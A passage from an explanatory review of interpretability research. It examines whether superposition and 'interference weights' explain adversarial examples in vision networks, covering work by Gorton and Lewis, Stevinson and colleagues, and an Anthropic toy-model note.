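| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 times |

The growth under PGD would be expected if errors compound. Under the single-step attack, the increase instead falls from almost 30% in the early stages to only 2% at the end. Gorton and Lewis attribute the difference to PGD's greater strength, which lets it exploit interference that has accumulated in the deeper layers.

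The counts do not show that the additional features interfere with one another. PGD searches for a perturbation that changes the final output, so a large disturbance in the last stage is likely whatever mechanism the attack uses. Gorton and Lewis report no counts for random noise of the same size. The sparse autoencoders may also represent attacked images poorly, splitting unfamiliar activity into many features that the network does not use.

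An appendix by Stevinson and colleagues partly addresses this last concern for a different network. They replaced the activity in one layer of a large vision transformer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The original transformer misclassified every attacked image they used, and the replacement raised accuracy on these images to only 1% or 2% in three of the layers they tested and to 11% in the last. The estimated features therefore retain most of what makes the attacks work. They also plotted how many features were active on clean, attacked and noisy images, but they present those results as exploratory.

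Gorton and Lewis's second kind of evidence from ResNet18 comes from comparing networks that received adversarial training of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But the activity of robust networks might be easier to compress for other reasons, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has tested such confounds. A different measure of superposition, used by Bereska and colleagues, can rise with robustness.

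It is also not entirely clear which network Gorton and Lewis analysed. They give the widths of its four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, but the last stage of ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions, while that of ResNet-50 has 2,048.

### Interference weights

If errors do pass from layer to layer, they must travel through the weights between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, describes how superposition creates unwanted connections between features. When two successive layers both store overlapping features, the overlaps connect many features in the first layer to a given feature in the second, even if only one should influence it. The note calls these unwanted connections interference weights.

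The toy autoencoder is the simplest example. Each entry of its overlap matrix WᵀW can also be read as the weight from one input feature to one output feature. The network is supposed to copy every feature, so the diagonal entries are real weights and most of the others are interference weights. Olah and colleagues define interference weights either as the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones or as weights whose removal would not increase the loss.

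Two of these autoencoders, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, were trained from different random seeds and stopped before training had finished. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the interference weights became more structured but still did not fully agree between the networks. An attack that relies on such weights should transfer poorly, which fits the low transfer rate between toy classifiers trained on uncorrelated data.

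Another experiment used two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occurred together. The weights between the groups varied more than those within each group, and some were very large and negative. This supports Wilkinson and Anley's idea that training does little to prevent interference between features that never occur together, at least in a toy model. A third network had to compute a more complicated function than copying, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Its real and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate them.

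Olah and colleagues measured these interference weights but did not attack any of the networks. They describe the weights' role in adversarial examples as a hypothesis and ask readers to treat all the note's claims with low confidence. A toy network with known features in several successive layers would allow a direct test. Researchers could attack it, record the error in every feature at each layer, and remove the interference weights between two layers to see whether the error stops growing.
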